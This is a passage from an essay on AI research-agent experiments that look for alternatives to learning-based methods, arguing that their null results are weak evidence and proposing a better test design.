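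A second reason is the systems' own limits. The agents with unpublished questions had far more freedom but used it badly, and the coding agents used much of theirs for tuning. Few people have tried wider search spaces, so it is hard to say how much these limits would matter there.

There may also be nothing to find, but the empty list is very weak evidence of that. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a good outside method exists. If the searches so far had only a 5% chance of finding it, their failure should lower your estimate to about 19%. If they had a 90% chance, the same failure should lower it to about 2%. Few of the searches could have recognised such a method, so 5% is closer to the truth than 90%.

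The digit experiment is the most relevant evidence because it ruled out learning but still required a good answer. The result was poor, as Sutton's view of a complex world would predict. But the experiment covered only one model and one kind of task, and Astra had to write each network in a single reply, without testing or revising it. A better experiment would give agents a task such as translation or image recognition, accept any program, and score accuracy at several amounts of compute, so that a promising method could start badly and still win. It would also need to run long enough that an agent could risk abandoning the familiar approach.
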